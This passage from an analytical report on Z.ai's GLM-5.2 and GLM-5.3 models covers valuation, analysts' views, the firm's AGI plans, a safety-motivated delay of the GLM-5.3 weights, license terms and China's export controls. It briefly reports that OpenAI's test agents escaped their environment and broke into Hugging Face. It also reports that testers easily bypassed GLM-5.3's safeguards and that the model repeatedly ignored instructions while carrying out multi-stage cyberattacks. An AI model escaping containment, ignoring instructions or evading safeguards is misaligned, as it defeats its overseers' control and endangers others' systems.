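| 2025 revenue | 1,580 | 620 |
| First half of 2026, doubled | 590 | 230 |
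| Latest reported annualised revenue | 280–330 | 65 |

The choice of measure therefore matters more than the fall in the share price. 北京日报 contrasted Z.ai's ratio of market value to revenue, over 1,000, with ratios in the tens for OpenAI and Anthropic, but Z.ai's figure uses the previous year's revenue and the others probably don't. At HK$1 trillion, Z.ai was worth 210 to 260 times its annualised revenue for May, which is still several times the American companies' ratios.

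The annualised figures are also hard to reconcile with the accounts. At $550 million a year, Z.ai would take in about 310 million yuan a month. If it did that in both May and June, those months brought in 65% of its half-year revenue, and the previous four averaged only about 80 million yuan each. Growth that steep is possible for a company that had just raised its prices and still had more demand than it could serve. Subscriptions paid in advance could also make the annualised figure higher than the revenue recorded in the accounts.

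The $1 billion figure needs more caution. A Goldman Sachs research report from early July, quoted at length in Langer's *Stor analyse fra Goldman* (2026), gives it as Z.ai's target for the end of 2026. Either the company reached it five months early or someone mistook the target for a result.

Analysts who liked the company still thought the June share price was too high. JPMorgan had just raised its target price to HK$1,800, and on the afternoon of 22 June the shares traded a third above that. The bank liked Z.ai because it could charge more. According to JPMorgan, Z.ai had charged a lower rate for some requests to GLM-5.1 but charges the higher rate for all requests to GLM-5.2, so customers pay more on average although the top rate is unchanged. The improvement in the new model came mostly from further training, so it costs Z.ai about as much to run as the old one, and profit margins should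 rise.

### Two views from Goldman Sachs

People often link Goldman Sachs with the argument that cheap open models threaten American AI companies and the spending that depends on them. The version that circulated in June came from the bank's trading floor. Durden notes that Rich Privorotsky, who had written that China's open models had caught up, heads the bank's Delta One desk. Such desks trade products that track share prices or indices one for one. They send clients short market comments, while research analysts publish forecasts and the assumptions behind them.

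According to 卜 in *高盛警告AI泡沫*, Privorotsky compared the AI market to a stretched rubber band in a note on 23 June. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta kept promising to spend more on data centres although their own shares were doing worse than the market, while the shares of suppliers such as Nvidia kept rising. Investors had priced the sector on the assumption that this spending would only grow, without allowing for even a slight cut. Meanwhile, technical progress in China and Japan was making AI much cheaper to run, which the spending forecasts did not yet reflect. As soon as one big spender cut back, investors would have to revalue the whole sector.

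GLM-5.2 matters to this argument because Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of the new computing power and must pay for it out of sales. If their customers can get similar work done for a fraction of the price, the two companies must lower their prices or lose business, and the data centres will earn less than their owners expected. 卜 also brings in the doubtful claim about 100,000 Huawei chips, but that claim isn't necessary to the argument, which depends on what customers pay.

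Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, called the week "another DeepSeek moment", according to 杨's *美股科技股集体承压，市场是否正在重演DeepSeek式冲击剧本？*. Jefferies added that companies might move their AI work from the cloud to their own servers, which would hurt cloud providers directly. This is the weakest part of the investors' argument, because running GLM-5.2 on a company's own server saves money only if the server is busy around the clock.

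The phrase "Zhipu moment" does not appear in the published extracts from Privorotsky's notes. The closest wording is in the July research report by Goldman analyst Ronald Keung, who wrote of a move from "DeepSeek's moment last year (on cost efficiency)" to "Zhipu's GLM moment this year". Keung meant that Chinese models had become intelligent enough to compete, which he saw mainly as an opportunity for their developers. The report ranks Z.ai and DeepSeek as the best-placed companies in text models.

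Goldman's research forecasts also suggest that spending will not collapse. Its American analysts expect the world to use 24 times as many tokens in 2030 as in 2026, so total revenue would fall only if the average price of a token dropped by more than 96%. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen that fast before, but customers have then tended to move to better and more expensive models. A Morgan Stanley trader took a similar view in June, describing the shift to cheaper models as a change in what companies will pay rather than a drop in demand for AI.

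Keung expects revenue from Chinese models to grow from 35 billion yuan in 2026 to 879 billion in 2030. If Z.ai got a tenth of that, or about $13 billion, its value on 17 July would be five times its 2030 revenue, and its June peak 13 times. But Goldman estimates that running the best Chinese models earns a gross margin of only 10–20%, according to 卜 in *高盛深度报告*. That would leave Z.ai $1.3–2.6 billion for research, training and everything else. Z.ai would need a much larger market share or much better margins to justify the June price.

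The MIT license makes both harder, since companies such as Alibaba can sell access to GLM-5.2 through their cloud services without paying Z.ai anything. Goldman expects Chinese developers to start asking cloud companies for a fee (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Shares in a well-placed company can also be expensive. Goldman recommended buying MiniMax partly because it traded at 13 times the annualised revenue expected at the end of the year. Z.ai traded at 65 times its $1 billion target in mid-July.

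### What happened to American AI shares

American AI shares had not fallen broadly by 22 June, six days after Z.ai published the weights. JPMorgan said investors were switching into Chinese AI shares rather than leaving the sector. By comparison, Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in a single day in January 2025 in reaction to DeepSeek's R1.

Share prices fell later that week. On 23 June South Korea's main share index dropped 10%, a day after a record close, and Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips for AI, each lost more than 12%. Futures on the Nasdaq, the American technology index, were down about 2.5%. On Friday 26 June the memory maker Micron fell by more than 7%, and AMD and Intel by more than 4%. Oracle, which builds data centres for AI companies, had lost 19% in five trading days.

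Cheap Chinese models were one explanation among several. The immediate trigger on 26 June was news that OpenAI might postpone its stock market listing, partly because SpaceX's shares had done poorly since it listed. JPMorgan's strategists also blamed excessive expectations, a lack of free cash and the large amount of new shares and debt coming to market. If GLM-5.2 was the main cause, investors took a week to react to a model whose scores and prices were already public. That is possible, because programmers needed time to try the model, but the timing only weakly supports the argument.

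Anthropic's listing was a better test, because the company sells the kind of coding work that GLM-5.2 was built to do more cheaply. It went public on 19 November, after investors had had five months to consider GLM-5.2 and four to consider Kimi K3. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the company sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each and ended the first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune (December 2026). At that price the company was worth around $2.2 trillion. Investors evidently did not believe that cheap open models were about to destroy Anthropic's business, and its growing share of companies' AI spending gave them some reason to doubt it.

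Anthropic's success counts against the claim that GLM-5.2 had already undermined the prices the best closed models can charge. It does not refute Privorotsky's weaker warning, which depended on a big spender cutting back and gave no date. OpenAI may be more vulnerable. Fortune reported in December that its revenue growth was said to be stagnating. This is what we would expect if the investors' argument were right, but losing customers to Anthropic would have the same effect.

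## Z.ai's AGI strategy and its decisions about openness

On 11 July 2026, two days after Z.ai set out to raise HK$31.4 billion, Tang Jie wrote to employees that the company would use the money to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of short-term sales. He called the plan "Touch High" and wrote that "anything short of the summit is failure", according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*.

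Z.ai has promised to spend all of the new money by the end of 2027, as 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) reports. That comes to about HK$1.8 billion a month, more than twice its revenue for all of 2025, so investors are paying for most of the research for now. The listing prospectus had already suggested that they would, since Knowledge Atlas, the company's name on the exchange, set aside only a tenth of the proceeds for business partners and strategic investments and another tenth for working capital.

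### What the company means by AGI

In its results for 2025, Knowledge Atlas says its sole objective since 2019 has been "enabling machines to think like humans." The Standard describes AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human intellect. Neither phrase includes a test for whether Z.ai has succeeded.

Tang came closer to one in a talk in Beijing on 10 January, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. He said that once AI can complete people's long tasks on their phones and computers, it will have achieved an occupation, meaning it can do a whole job. GLM-5.2 was a long way from that, failing 87% of its SWE-Marathon runs. Tang's idea of human thinking also goes well beyond work to include lasting memory, the ability to combine sight, sound and touch (GLM-5.2 can't process images), and perhaps one day consciousness.

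The annual results also contain a formula, "AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale". It has no units, so it can't be used for calculations. The idea is that a more intelligent model sells for a higher price, and that income also depends on how many tokens people use.

### Long tasks and models that train models

The July letter names four priorities: long tasks, systems of autonomous agents, "fully self training" and safety governance.

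In a post on X in May, Tang called long tasks the most likely breakthrough of the year. He compared today's models to a well-read adviser and future ones to an employee who receives a goal and works on it for hours or weeks. His example was finding a software flaw, which requires a hacker to read the code, set up a test system, try different attacks, discard false alarms and confirm the result. An AI model may be no more talented than the best hackers, but thousands of copies of it can run day and night. Tang added that a model would also have to judge its own work and keep learning.

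The second priority is to have many such agents work together like a company. Some would plan, write code or test it, while others would allocate computing power and check other agents' work.

In self-training, models would create new knowledge by playing against each other. This worked for Go, where the rules settle who has won, but most work has no such rules and needs a judge. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai dealt with this when it trained GLM-5.2's successor. Agents built some of the training environments, and a separate grader agent scored the model's attempts. Z.ai built each grader without showing it the reference solution, and trusted the grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. For the discount bug, a grader would have to pass a working fix and fail the original program. That test excludes useless graders, but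 one that passes could still accept a fix that breaks refunds.

Models therefore already do part of the work of training models at Z.ai, though people still choose the goals and check the judges.

### Was Tang right about Fable?

In the January talk, Tang said that the gap with American companies "might still be widening", because most of their models were closed and Chinese developers were using open source to make themselves feel good. By June he was much more confident, and told Elon Musk that open-weight models with Fable's abilities would arrive before the first quarter of 2027, as Lambert noted at the time.

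The table lists the eight tests for which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model card has scores for every model it compares. Z.ai ran many of these tests itself.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 81.0 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
| DeepSWE (software changes) | 46.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| CyberGym (known security flaws) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
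| Toolathlon Verified (using tools) | 59.9 | 76.5 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| AutomationBench (automating workflows) | 26.2 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 23.8 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 23.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 59.8 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work, Elo) | 1508 | 1682 | 1769 | 1743 |

GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on five of the eight and Kimi K3 beat it on four, mostly by small margins. Lambert likewise placed GLM-5.3 "more or less at the frontier of agentic coding benchmarks". The exception was building exploits, where GLM-5.3 was still well behind Fable 5 on ExploitGym.

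Raschka's December comparison of open and closed models is better evidence because it doesn't rely on Z.ai's own tests. It implies that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out nearly two months before Tang's deadline, was ahead of the original Fable 5. Tang's forecast was right for general ability, though probably not for exploits. But it concerned only the original Fable 5, and by December Anthropic had moved on to Fable 5.2.

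### Why Z.ai gives the weights away

When it launched GLM-5.2, Z.ai said that the path to AGI must not be enclosed by walls. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tang argued in July that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. He has a point, since CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai for anything. But the same openness lets users remove a model's safeguards, which Tang's slogan doesn't address.

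Openness also helps Z.ai attract the foreign customers it needs. A programmer who would hesitate to send code to a Chinese service can first try the model on a familiar American host. *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) describes the release as part of an effort by Chinese companies to attract users put off by rising American prices. Z.ai's subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. Lambert suspects that Z.ai chose an unusual Saturday launch to take advantage of criticism of Anthropic, which was being called hostile to open science because of silent safeguards that affected AI researchers.

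Z.ai earns money if these users then buy its API or Coding Plan, and nothing if they stay with another host. If Z.ai served 40% of all tokens used with an open GLM model, openness would increase its own sales only by raising total use to more than 2.5 times what it would be with a closed model. Nobody outside the company knows its actual share or how much openness raises use. The company's formula leaves out these factors, as well as the effect of cheaper hosts, which hold down the price Z.ai can charge.

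Alibaba has less to lose from releasing free models because it can profit from renting out the computers that run them. Lin Junyang, technical lead for its Qwen models, said at the January event that much of his team's business was tied to the customers of Alibaba's cloud division.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August, four days before Artificial Analysis ranked it level with the best open-weight model. Subscribers could use it immediately, but Axios reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

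In the model card, Z.ai writes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". The improvement can't have been a complete surprise, since Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, the task Tang described in May. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had not meant to improve exploit-building so much. In Z.ai's own tests, the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4%.

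During the delay, only selected security partners were to get the sensitive exploit features. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security teams, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, as having tested the model. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, which Z.ai recorded in a public ledger. Axios counts more than 1,000 of the flaws as critical or high-risk, while the article cited above calls them medium to high. The trials show what the model can do to other people's software, but not whether it would refuse to help a criminal. The model card has detailed notes on more than a dozen capability tests but gives no result for refusals or jailbreaks.

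A delay can still help if developers use it to fix the flaws. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days to fix a single flaw, so two weeks was very little time to fix more than two thousand, unless Z.ai had reported many of them earlier. The delay also helped Z.ai commercially, because nobody else could sell the model during those two weeks.

Z.ai then published the weights roughly on schedule. The Italian IT company noze, in *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, dates the release to 25 August, three days early. Hugging Face's identifier for the model contains the same date, but it shows when Z.ai created the page, which may have stayed private for a few days. The weights were certainly public by 2 September, when noze counted 94,403 downloads, and the total had reached 442,064 by 8 September. Anyone can download the weights without applying for access.

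Z.ai had admitted in August that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were out, so vetting partners protected nobody after that point. Whatever Z.ai did to strengthen the safeguards had little visible effect. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to a report by Fasano and colleagues, who themselves found its safeguards easy to bypass. In October Irregular found that the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and that, in separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

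Competitors had objected before the release. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The warning was awkward because OpenAI's own test agents had recently escaped their environment and broken into Hugging Face, an attack that GLM-5.2 helped to investigate. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated. In July American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 could not run arbitrary code in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. But this offers limited reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored far higher on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests than Kimi K3, at 32.2%.

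Z.ai had taken none of these steps with GLM-5.2. It released no results on the model's safeguards and did not respond when Axios asked for comment on an article about the hacking risk. The warning, the ledger and the fixed date were improvements, even though both models ended up equally free to download.

### A new condition in the license

GLM-5.3 has its own license instead of the MIT license. According to noze, it follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over any twelve months, the company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. The condition doesn't apply to companies that build the model into their own products or only pass requests on to another host.

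The review requirement is oddly targeted for a safety measure. It exempts criminals with private servers and small hosts with no staff to watch for abuse. It applies to large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba, which are better equipped than most to detect misuse and could take the most business from Z.ai. The requirement would make more sense as a way to bargain with these companies over fees, though Z.ai presents it as a security measure.

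For nearly everyone else, the license works like the MIT license. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is under the MIT license itself, and by 2 September people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the full model.

### What Z.ai had promised on safety

In May 2024 Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. It was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. They promised to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025.

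Z.ai published no framework for GLM-5.2, even though the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. When it delayed GLM-5.3, it gave a reason and a date but didn't identify a limit that the model had reached, so outsiders can't predict which future models it would withhold for longer or permanently.

In his July letter, Tang makes safety one of the four priorities and calls for constraints that grow with a model's abilities. He names mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's inner workings produce its decisions, as a main line of research, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). Such research might one day reveal a hidden backdoor or a dangerous skill before release, but it would not by itself stop someone from retraining a published model.

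### China's draft export controls

Z.ai may not remain free to decide what it publishes. Popa reported in July that the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to the country's best open models. Yet on 30 July an article on the Beijing Municipal Government's website, *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026), praised the company for releasing GLM-5.2 without geographic restrictions.

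On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 should be exempt. Later open releases that fall under the controls would need a licence, which companies could get through a simplified procedure. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

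The proposal did not stop open releases, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks later. It doesn't cover foreigners who use a model through a website or an API, so if the rules take effect in this form, Z.ai could sell access to a new model abroad without a licence but might need one to publish the weights. Z.ai already has a commercial reason to keep its best models closed, and the rules would add a legal one.
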